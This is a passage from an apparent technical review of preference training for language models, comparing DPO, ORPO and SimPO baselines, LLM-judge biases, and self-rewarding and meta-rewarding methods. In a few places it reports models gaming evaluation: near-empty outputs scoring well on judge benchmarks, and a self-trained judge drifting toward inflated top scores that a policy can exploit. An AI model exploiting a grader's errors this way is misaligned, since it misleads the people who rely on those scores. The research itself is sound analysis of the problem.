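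Judges also make systematic errors. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers by the same model, it gave the same verdict after their order was swapped in only 65% of cases. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so this inconsistency favours neither side on average, but it still adds noise. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about ten percentage points higher than people did, though they had too little data to call this self-preference. In maths, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 when it first solved the problem itself and then used its solution as a reference. On the hard answer pairs of *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o picked the better answer 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Neither AlpacaEval nor MT-Bench is therefore good evidence of whether training has made a model more accurate on difficult questions.

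Both measures are more sensitive to how a model answers than to how much knowledge it has. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The training had changed the model's answers in ways that GPT-4 rated more highly, but had added little knowledge. Outputs with almost no information have also scored highly on benchmarks of this kind.

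## The baseline: DPO and ORPO trained on annotated pairs

The natural baseline for a method without annotated pairs is ordinary preference training from the same starting model. Many papers take that baseline from Meng and colleagues, who trained four starting models with nine losses, including DPO, ORPO and SimPO. Other papers often copy their 2024 figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. That model began with a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 17.1%, which rose to 26.8% with DPO, 24.5% with ORPO and 32.1% with SimPO. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the starting model scored 6.2, compared with 6.3 after DPO, 6.4 after ORPO and 6.6 after SimPO. These scores are too close to rank the losses. With the older GPT-4 as the judge, every version scored at least a point higher, and ORPO scored above SimPO.

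Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a lower figure for SimPO, 30.4%, in a table in *Just Say What You Want*. They write that they copied their baselines from the SimPO paper. For this model, the table's LC win rates for DPO and ORPO match the original, but several other entries do not. ORPO's "raw win rate" of 20.8% is its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, and two other methods have their raw win rates in the LC column. SimPO's MT-Bench score has been changed to 6.4. The SimPO paper gives 32.1% in its main results, ablations and appendix. Its July and September 2024 additions cover a new ranker and new models but do not replace that figure. A paper that uses 30.4% therefore overstates its lead over SimPO by 1.7 points.

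### Who ranked the pairs

PairRM, rather than a person or GPT-4, ranked the pairs behind these Mistral results. In this set-up, which has become common for instruction-tuned models, the starting model generates five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM picks the best and the worst. The set-up still depends indirectly on annotation, because PairRM learned from annotated comparisons. A method that matches this baseline without any reward model has found a substitute for those comparisons, but it has not necessarily matched training on GPT-4's own rankings.

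For that stricter comparison, Meng and colleagues also started from base models. They fine-tuned each on about 200,000 public dialogues, then trained it on UltraFeedback's original answers and GPT-4's rankings of them. The Mistral model's score rose from 8.4% to 15.1% with DPO, 14.7% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO. The Llama-3-8B model's score rose from 6.2% to 18.2% with DPO, 12.2% with ORPO and 22.0% with SimPO.

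These scores are much lower than those of the instruction-tuned models, but the starting model, the answers and the ranker all changed together, so the gap is not evidence that PairRM ranks better than GPT-4. When Sun, Li and colleagues kept PairRM as the ranker throughout, the stronger model gained more from its own answers and the weaker one gained more from UltraFeedback's. The half-way set-up is therefore probably the harder baseline to beat when the starting model is strong, and UltraFeedback's answers probably make the harder baseline when it is weak.

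### How far the same baseline moves

Two later papers report much higher scores for DPO. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.1% for the same Mistral model, 8.3 points above the 2024 figure. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports 41.8%, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table lists the published LC win rates. ArmoRM is a stronger reward model than PairRM.

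| Starting model and ranker | Source | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PairRM | Meng and colleagues | 17.1% | 26.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PairRM | Yuan and colleagues | – | 35.1% | – | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | Meng and colleagues | 26.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | Yuan and colleagues | – | 40.9% | – | 46.0% |
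| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | Sun | – | 41.8% | – | 44.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | Meng and colleagues | 26.0% | 48.2% | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, ArmoRM | Meng and colleagues | 51.1% | 67.8% | – | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, ArmoRM | Sun | – | 66.9% | – | 73.1% |

The increase from 26.8% to 41.8% with Llama comes almost entirely from the choice of starting model, not from progress in DPO. Sun trained on the pairs that Meng and colleagues had released, and the three DPO scores for this model and ranker are within 1.5 points of one another. Llama starts 8.9 points above Mistral, and in the 2024 experiments it also gained more from DPO (14.3 points, compared with 9.7 for Mistral).

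The rise on Mistral is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues used the released pairs too, with the same answers and rankings. Their batch size, number of epochs and sampling temperature match the 2024 ones. For DPO they tried two learning rates and two values of $\beta$, all within the wider range that Meng and colleagues had searched. Neither better data nor a wider search therefore explains the rise.

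All five losses that appear in both papers scored 6 to 11 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 in 2026 than in 2024. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 mostly technical requests, all five scored slightly lower. DPO, for example, fell from 16.3% to 15.4%. If the training had produced better models, Arena-Hard scores ought to have risen too, so the gains point to a change in how the AlpacaEval answers were produced or scored. Yuan and colleagues mention one change in their evaluation, a newer release of vLLM, the software that generated the answers. That may be the cause, but no experiment isolates its effect.

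A reader also can't simply subtract eight points from the newer scores, because DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 0.6 points above the 2024 figure with the same pipeline. The main results do not include a score for the untrained Mistral model, which would show how much of the rise is unrelated to preference training.

### What a better ranker adds

The largest change with a clear cause comes from the ranking. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM to rank the answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping the same starting model and adding no new human or GPT-4 rankings. DPO gained 7.9 points, ORPO 9.6 and SimPO 9.0, and the other six losses also improved. They also gave SimPO new values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so part of its gain may come from tuning.

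A simple model shows why the ranker matters so much when the pair consists of the best and worst of several samples. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the ranker's scores do too, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The highest of five scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest equally far below. The expected true qualities are then

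$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}] \approx 1.16\,\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{rejected}}] \approx -1.16\,\rho$$

in standard deviations. With $\rho = 0.5$, the chosen answer is 0.58 above average. With $\rho = 0.8$, it is 0.93 above, although the answers themselves are no better. Taking the extremes also reduces the number of wrong labels. At $\rho = 0.5$, a ranker would put two random answers in the wrong order one time in three, but would confuse the best and worst of five only about one time in five.

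The model is too favourable to real rankers in assuming that their errors are the same size everywhere. If a reward model overrates a particular kind of odd answer, such answers will collect among its top choices. The 2024 experiments always paired the best sample with the worst, so they measure the effect of a better ranker but not the effect of a wider or narrower gap. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, which suggests that the choice of the best sample matters more than the choice of the worst.

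Better rankings also narrowed some of the differences between losses. With ArmoRM, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO still led after length control because its answers were shorter, averaging 1,777 characters compared with 2,000 for DPO.

### What happens to ORPO with its own SFT stage

ORPO looks like a weak baseline in the 2024 results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM, it trailed DPO by 11.8 points, although both were trained on the same pairs. But the controlled comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggests that the odds-ratio comparison itself is not the cause.

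The first experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and only UltraFeedback. SFT on the chosen answers gave an LC win rate of 6.7%. ORPO was then tested in its original one-stage form and in two arrangements with a separate SFT stage, with settings tuned for each. The one-stage version could train for two epochs, so that it got a similar amount of training to SFT followed by preference training.

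| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then only ORPO's odds-ratio term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Adding an SFT stage did not help by itself. The gain came from also removing the SFT term from the loss, which brought ORPO level with DPO on LC win rate. Some algebra suggests why. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the length-averaged likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, ORPO's odds-ratio penalty expands to

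$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_w}{\text{odds}_l}\right) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first term on the right is already the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The usual ORPO loss adds a second copy of it, which dominates the loss at the small penalty weights used in the original ORPO paper. The model then mostly learns to imitate the chosen answer and learns little about what makes it better than the rejected one.

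The copied baselines come from Meng and colleagues, who applied the full ORPO loss to models that had already had SFT, the arrangement that did worst in the controlled study. Their figures of 24.5% and 28.5% are fair results for ORPO as published, but they probably understate what an odds-ratio loss can do with the same pairs. Their own SimPO experiment is consistent with this, since adding an SFT term lowered its LC win rate on Llama from 53.7% to 41.4%.

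The SFT term helps preserve maths ability, which AlpacaEval does not measure. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training. After training on PairRM's rankings, it scored 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, but 64.6% with ORPO. In the later experiment with ArmoRM, adding the SFT term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%. Someone who needs a model that can still do arithmetic might reasonably prefer ORPO, even though it is the weaker baseline on AlpacaEval.

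Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO a $\beta$, which multiplies the log of the odds ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\text{odds}_w}{\text{odds}_l}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary penalty. A smaller $\beta$ makes the gradient on a pair weaker at first but slower to fade. When the chosen answer's odds are 100 times those of the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the log odds ratio is 0.010 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.045 for $\beta = 0.5$. Tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points to ORPO's LC win rate on Llama 3.1 8B, and the best value was 0.5.

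### How much the loss matters once the data are fixed

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on the same annotated pairs, using ORPO in this form. They fine-tuned each base model on the same dialogues and trained it on UltraFeedback. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$, usually with several learning rates. Four of the losses, including DPO, ORPO and SimPO, are pairwise and compare the two answers, while the other four are pointwise and treat each answer separately.

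On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, no method won consistently. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the most extreme result on every measure (p = 0.014). Mistral-7B showed the same separation. The best pairwise loss varied by model and measure. ORPO was best overall on the larger Llama, while on Mistral SimPO led on Arena-Hard and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, led on LC win rate. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts, DPO, ORPO and SimPO all won between 90% and 92% of comparisons.

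Their explanation is that a pointwise loss keeps raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected one's even when the model already ranks the pair correctly, which takes up capacity the model could use for harder pairs. Very easy tasks leave capacity to spare, and very hard ones need more than the model has under either kind of loss, so the difference appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

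The size of the hyperparameter search also affects such comparisons. The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.005 on Mistral, but Meng and colleagues had tried nothing below 0.01. Their stated ranges allow 12 combinations of settings for DPO, 16 for ORPO and 48 for SimPO, which has an extra parameter. They did tune every method, which many papers do not, but the search was more likely to include a good setting for SimPO. This may explain some of SimPO's lead over DPO in 2024.

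The learning rate alone can change a result by more than the usual gap between loss functions. Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at several rates. Raising the rate from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ increased the LC win rate from 38.8% to 44.6%, and a further increase to $10^{-6}$ brought the win rate to 53.7%. But that last increase also lowered the score on GSM8K without worked examples from 77.0% to 57.4%, and on the knowledge test MMLU from 62.3% to 54.9%. Choosing the Llama model with the 53.7% win rate therefore means accepting weaker performance on other tasks. Gemma-2-9B-it showed no such trade-off, and its LC win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% at the three rates they tried.

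### Which comparisons are fair

Xu and colleagues' result on Mistral-7B-Instruct shows what can go wrong with a copied baseline. Their method's LC win rate of 34.5% is 4.1 points above the SimPO figure in their table, but 2.4 points above the correct SimPO figure. It is also 0.6 points below the score for plain DPO in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. These differences don't show whether the new pairs are better than the old ones, because each compares scores from separate pipelines.

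A fair test runs DPO and the new method from the same starting model and prompts, with the same generation software, judge and opponent. It also reports the starting model's score so that readers can compare gains. This matters more now that the judge used for the 2024 figures is no longer available. Other controls depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model can grade as well as a reward model, both graders should rank the same sampled answers. If the claim is about a new way of generating answers, both runs should use the same loss, preferably DPO or another pairwise loss, because an ORPO baseline with its SFT term may be too easy to beat.

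Equal tuning effort means searching equally widely, testing the same abilities and choosing the best settings by the same rule. That rule can itself depend on labels. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings by the loss on held-out preference pairs, which a method without annotated pairs would not have. Choosing by AlpacaEval score would let GPT-4's judgements guide the training, and the final score would partly reflect the number of settings tried. To avoid annotated preferences entirely, researchers have to fix the settings in advance or choose them by a measure that needs no such labels.

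## A model that grades its own answers: Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

The most direct way to do without an outside grader is to let the model grade its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model wrote four answers to each prompt. It then used a grading prompt to score each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores varied between readings, so the team averaged three per answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The model trained on these pairs with DPO then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

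The wording of the grading prompt had a large effect. With the additive prompt, a model fine-tuned only on human-written answers ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time. With a prompt that asked it to choose from five described levels of quality, it agreed with people only 26.6% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected by chance, probably because many pairs received tied scores.

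In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, two rounds of self-training raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, while the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The paper predates the length-controlled (LC) win rate, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from longer answers. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.25, but maths, code and reasoning improved less than the other categories. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later extended self-grading to the individual steps of a maths solution because the original method did poorly on maths.

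The model also became a slightly better judge, although neither round trained it to judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is an instruction-following task, so training the model to follow instructions also improves its grading. They tested only three versions of one model, and they expected the improvement to level off.

### Judging the judgements

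In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) identified the lack of judge training as a likely cause of the levelling off. If answers improve while grading doesn't, the scores soon stop separating good answers from better ones, or the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They therefore added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements to produce pairs for training the judge.

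Meta-Rewarding started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 5,000 new prompts in each of four rounds. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times, which makes about 385,000 judgements per round. Each judgement was a short written justification followed by a score out of 5. The team discarded judgements that a program could not parse and averaged the remaining scores for each answer. Averaging reduces ties, which are often a problem with single whole-number scores, because the averages can differ by small fractions of a point.

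To train the judge, Meta-Rewarding used the one answer per prompt whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge saw the prompt, the answer, the scoring rules and two of the answer's eleven judgements, and chose the judgement that applied the rules more accurately. It compared all 55 pairs of judgements, each in both orders.

Showing both orders exposes position bias but doesn't remove it, so Wu and colleagues also weighted the wins. The weight $\omega_1$ for a win in first position is the share of all wins that went to the second position, and $\omega_2$ is the share that went to the first. A win in the favoured position therefore counts for less. The entry for judgement $m$ against judgement $n$ in the comparison matrix is

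$$B_{mn} = \omega_1\,[m \text{ wins when shown first}] + \omega_2\,[m \text{ wins when shown second}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Every judgement then gets an Elo score $\varepsilon$, named after the rating system in chess. The scores are the values that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, fitted to judgements instead of answers. For example, if 60% of all wins went to the first position, then $\omega_1 = 0.4$ and $\omega_2 = 0.6$. Judgement A beats B and B beats C, both times in both orders, so $B_{AB} = B_{BC} = 1$. Between A and C, the meta-judge picks whichever comes first, which gives each of them 0.4. The best fit is about 0.91 for A, 0 for B and $-0.91$ for C. A becomes the chosen judgement and C the rejected one, even though their direct comparison was a tie.

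The meta-judge also favoured long judgements. To stop the judge from becoming wordier, Meta-Rewarding dropped pairs whose chosen judgement exceeded about 1,000 characters. It then used DPO to train the model on both answer pairs and judgement pairs for the first two rounds, and on answer pairs only for the third and fourth.

### The shortest good answer against the longest poor one

Judges tend to favour long answers, so pairing the highest score with the lowest often teaches a model to write more. Wu and colleagues countered this when choosing the pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The top and bottom bands are

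$$\big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

The rule treats all answers within a band as about equally good. The chosen answer is the shortest in the top band, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom band. Here are seven invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Average score | Length (characters) |
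|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.5 | 1,500 |
| C | 4.3 | 1,900 |
| D | 4.0 | 1,300 |
| E | 3.6 | 1,200 |
| F | 3.3 | 2,400 |
| G | 3.0 | 1,000 |

With $\rho = 0$, the bands contain only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so the pair is A over G, and the chosen answer is 1,600 characters longer than the rejected one. With $\rho = 0.32$, the top band starts at 4.09 and contains A, B and C, while the bottom band ends at 3.51 and contains F and G. The pair becomes B over F. The chosen answer is then 900 characters shorter than the rejected one, and the score gap shrinks only from 1.6 to 1.2.

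With $\rho = 0.4$, the top band extends down to 3.96 and includes D, which is shorter than B. D is then the chosen answer and F the rejected one, with a score gap of only 0.7. A larger $\rho$ therefore gives up some of the quality contrast for brevity. Above 0.5 the bands overlap, and the chosen answer could even have a lower score than the rejected one.

Wu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. In the first round, they also filtered out chosen answers longer than 2,500 characters. Without the rule in the last round, answers would have averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

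### Four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Before the first round, the team fine-tuned the model on examples of grading. They then compared Meta-Rewarding with a self-rewarding baseline that used the same prompts and length controls but had no meta-judge.

| Model | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% | 8.32 | 7.91 |
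| After judge fine-tuning | 25.5% | 24.2% | 8.14 | 7.75 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 26.9% | 23.2% | 8.14 | 7.67 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 8.20 | 7.59 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 34.9% | 28.2% | 8.23 | 7.73 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 8.38 | 7.68 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 27.9% | 25.1% | 8.26 | 7.73 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 8.79 | 7.60 |
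| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 35.5% | 27.6% | 8.73 | 7.95 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 39.4% | 29.1% | 8.74 | 7.84 |

The 22.9% for the starting model is a published figure. Wu and colleagues measured 24.6%, and the difference is probably due to a different prompt template. Starting from 24.6%, judge fine-tuning added about one point and the four rounds of Meta-Rewarding added another 14. Average answer length hardly changed, so the gain does not come from longer answers.

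Most of this gain also appears without the meta-judge. Self-rewarding with length control added 10 points after judge fine-tuning, and the meta-judge added four more. The four-point gap is slightly more than chance differences between test questions would explain, but each method had only one training run. The gap was between 0.6 and 2.3 points in the first three rounds and widened in round 4, when neither method was training the judge and $\rho$ was 0.4 for Meta-Rewarding but 0.1 for the baseline. With $\rho = 0.3$, the baseline reached 35.8%, so the different settings probably don't explain the whole gap. The paper lists the value of $\rho$ and the saved checkpoint for each round but gives no rule for choosing them.

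The length rule itself also had little effect on the LC win rate. In round 4 of the baseline, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 increased the rate from 34.7% to 35.8% and shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. Removing pairs with long chosen answers instead gave a lower rate, 32.9%.

On MT-Bench, the first-turn gain of 0.4 is about twice the standard error of one turn's score. The second-turn scores are harder to interpret because most of the self-rewarding baseline's 0.24-point drop from the starting model had already occurred during judge fine-tuning. Although all the training prompts were single requests, neither method clearly damaged the model's ability to handle a follow-up.

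After four rounds of self-grading, the final 39.4% is close to what DPO achieves on this model with a weak outside ranker trained on annotated comparisons, but well below the result with a strong one. Meng and colleagues reached 40.3% with PairRM and 48.2% with the stronger ArmoRM, though they used different prompts and a separate pipeline. Wu and colleagues cite 38.8% for SPPO, an iterative method whose reward model learned from human and GPT-4 preferences.

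A larger outside model is not always a better grader. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size of their policy, to choose the pairs of answers, the first round ended at 24.6% instead of 27.9%, which they suspect was due to length bias. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did almost as well when trained on its own judgements as when trained on those of judges with up to 30 billion parameters.

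### Whether the judge got better

If the meta-judge works as intended, the model should grade more accurately after training. Wu and colleagues tested this on 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, keeping only pairs where GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The starting model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 56.0% of them. After four rounds, agreement was 57.4% with Meta-Rewarding and 53.0% with self-rewarding. With 170 pairs, the standard error is nearly four points, so neither change is convincing.

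A second test was closer to how training uses the judge. The model ranked seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the top and bottom ones. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with 61.0% of the starting model's choices and 73.5% after judge fine-tuning. After round 2, it agreed with 72.3% of the choices under Meta-Rewarding and 60.0% under self-rewarding. The meta-judge seems to have helped the judge early on, but by round 4 self-rewarding had caught up without it, with both near 79%.

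Agreement with people's rankings of human-written answers followed a similar course, rising from 62.8% to 66.6% in the second round of Meta-Rewarding and falling to 63.0% by the fourth. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing difference between the model's answers, which the judge is trained on, and the human-written answers in the test. A better judge therefore does not fully explain the final lead on AlpacaEval, which was largest when the two judges were about equally good.

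These agreement rates are low. If true quality and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions, agreement on 57.4% of random pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. The answer the judge scores highest out of seven would then be only 0.3 standard deviations better than average. This rough calculation treats GPT-4's verdicts as the truth, but it may explain why self-grading needs several rounds to achieve what a good reward model achieves in one.

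### Labels behind the self-judge

Neither method requires people to rank new answers, but human preferences had already shaped both judges. The judges learned to grade from examples based on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the answers. A model fine-tuned on the highest-ranked answers graded other answers in the collection, and Yuan and colleagues kept the gradings that matched the volunteers' rankings.

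| | Self-Rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | Meta-Rewarding (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None | None |
| Starting model | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human answers that people ranked highest | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an undisclosed history |
| Reward model or filter | The model itself, with Claude 2 deciding when to stop training | The model itself |
| Seed examples | 1,630 gradings that agree with human rankings | The same set of gradings |
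| Choice of prompts | Written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | 20,000, also written by Llama 2-Chat 70B |

Fine-tuning on these gradings raised the Llama 2 model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, a larger gain than the three points added by the two rounds of self-training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same kind of fine-tuning changed agreement by only 0.4 points. That model may already have learned most of what the gradings could teach during its own preference training.

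The prompts are a weaker link to human judgement. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which generated them, was trained on more than a million human annotations, but it supplied only requests. Claude 2 influenced Self-Rewarding more directly, because its comparisons of successive checkpoints helped select the final model. Both methods meet the "no new pairs" standard for training data, but they still depend on annotated preferences. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise places self-trained judges between human evaluation and rewards that don't use human evaluation. Their exact position depends on the evidence that anchors the judge.

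### Why the gains run out

Training the judge on its own comparisons soon distorted it. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for the same kind of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Scores clustered near the maximum make it harder to tell which answer is better. Position bias grew too. When both judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge preferred the first one 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Wu and colleagues say that this bias limited further improvement in the third round.

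The answers also become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its initial size. This slows learning because a DPO step raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the two are nearly the same, these effects almost cancel and the model changes very little.

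They address this by taking the two answers from different points in training. The rejected answer usually comes from the initial model, whose answers don't improve. The chosen answer can come from a "future" model, made by training the current model on a first set of pairs. The current model still grades all the answers. Each round involves two training runs, so two rounds take about as much compute as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

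On Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval judge, the LC win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 27.9% with the new method. The second-turn MT-Bench score rose from 3.79 to 4.66 and 4.94. Four rounds with old rejected answers but no future model reached 25.7%, so most of the improvement over ordinary self-rewarding came from the old rejected answers. This fits the explanation of shrinking contrast, although Pan and colleagues had found that varying the rejected answers in a fixed dataset made little difference. The method helped much less on a 3-billion-parameter model, where the LC win rate stayed near 3.4%.

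The method uses more labels than its self-grading suggests. The initial model learned from top-ranked Open Assistant and UltraFeedback answers, and from about 1,900 UltraFeedback examples with GPT-4o judgements that agreed with the dataset's GPT-4 scores. Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a model trained for grading, improved the results further.

Shrinking contrast stalls training, but inaccurate self-grading can make the model worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate the judge has to be in one setting. Llama-3.1-8B answered safety questions and gave each of its own answers a yes-or-no verdict, with GPT-5 as the outside judge. The team flipped a fixed share of Llama's verdicts to lower its starting accuracy while keeping the model and recipe the same. With no flips, the model agreed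 with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers, and its share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. At about 81% agreement that share hardly changed, and at 72% it fell by 13.3 points.

To separate the effect of wrong labels from the feedback they cause, the team repeated the training at 72% starting agreement with a judge frozen in its initial state. The first update was identical in both runs. Over the next two rounds, the share of good answers fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the model, and by 0.1 when it was frozen. Bad verdicts had made the model a worse judge, which led to more bad verdicts. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 71.8% agreement, deteriorated without any flipped labels. The thresholds apply to yes-or-no safety verdicts and don't carry over to pairwise agreement on chat answers, but the comparison is a reason to check a self-judge's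 accuracy before letting it change.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge frozen and trains the grading criteria instead. A Qwen3-8B model writes the answers and also a rubric for each prompt, which a 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies. The rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the better of two answers higher. One way to decide which is better is to assume that a newer version of the model writes better answers than an older one. The judge's scores then serve as rewards for training the model's answers by reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 69.3% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 59.7% with a trained reward model. No person or strong model ranked the answers for this training, but labels based on the model's version are only right while the model is improving.

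### Giving the judge a reference answer

A model that trains only on its own answers and verdicts receives no new information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues this using information theory, and notes that models trained with several self-training methods stop improving or get worse after many rounds. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, add outside information by showing the self-judge a good answer to the same request. This reference answer is a demonstration and does not rank the model's own answers.

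The first test used 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with reference answers from GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 79.1% with references, compared with 73.7% for the best prompt without them. Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed close to 86%. Adding a reference to an existing prompt without explaining how to use it gave an average of only 74.0%. The prompt that reached 79.1% included instructions to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it.

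DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which cost about $40, and the team fine-tuned each starting model on them. The fine-tuned model wrote five answers to each prompt and compared all ten pairs, using the reference as a guide. The team then trained it with DPO on the best and worst answers. The table gives LC win rates, and the methods in the last three rows all start from the model fine-tuned on references.

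| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 14.4% |
| DPO with ArmoRM, without references | 49.2% | 32.6% |
| SFT on the references | 53.9% | 48.8% |
| DPO, self-judge without references | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| DPO, self-judge with references | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9% | 66.8% |

Llama gained 48.1 points in total, of which 28.9 came from imitating DeepSeek-V3, 13.6 from grading without references, and 5.6 from showing the references to the judge. With the references, the self-judge almost matched ArmoRM on Llama and beat it on Qwen. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 58.7% with the reference-guided judge and 58.6% with ArmoRM.

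This compares two graders on the same prompts and the same fine-tuned model, so it is better evidence for self-judging than Meta-Rewarding's match with copied baselines. The judge needs no new preference labels, but it needs 60,000 answers from a strong model. A project that already has such answers for SFT can reuse them for the judge at no extra annotation cost.

Weaker references reduced the gain mainly at the imitation step. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, SFT brought Llama to only 28.7%. Self-grading without references then added 13.9 points, almost exactly as much as it had after SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers, and showing the references to the judge added another 1.8. On Arena-Hard, however, the weaker references raised the self-judged model's score from 41.7% to 58.3%, nearly the same final score as with DeepSeek-V3's references.

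## Pairs made by changing the prompt

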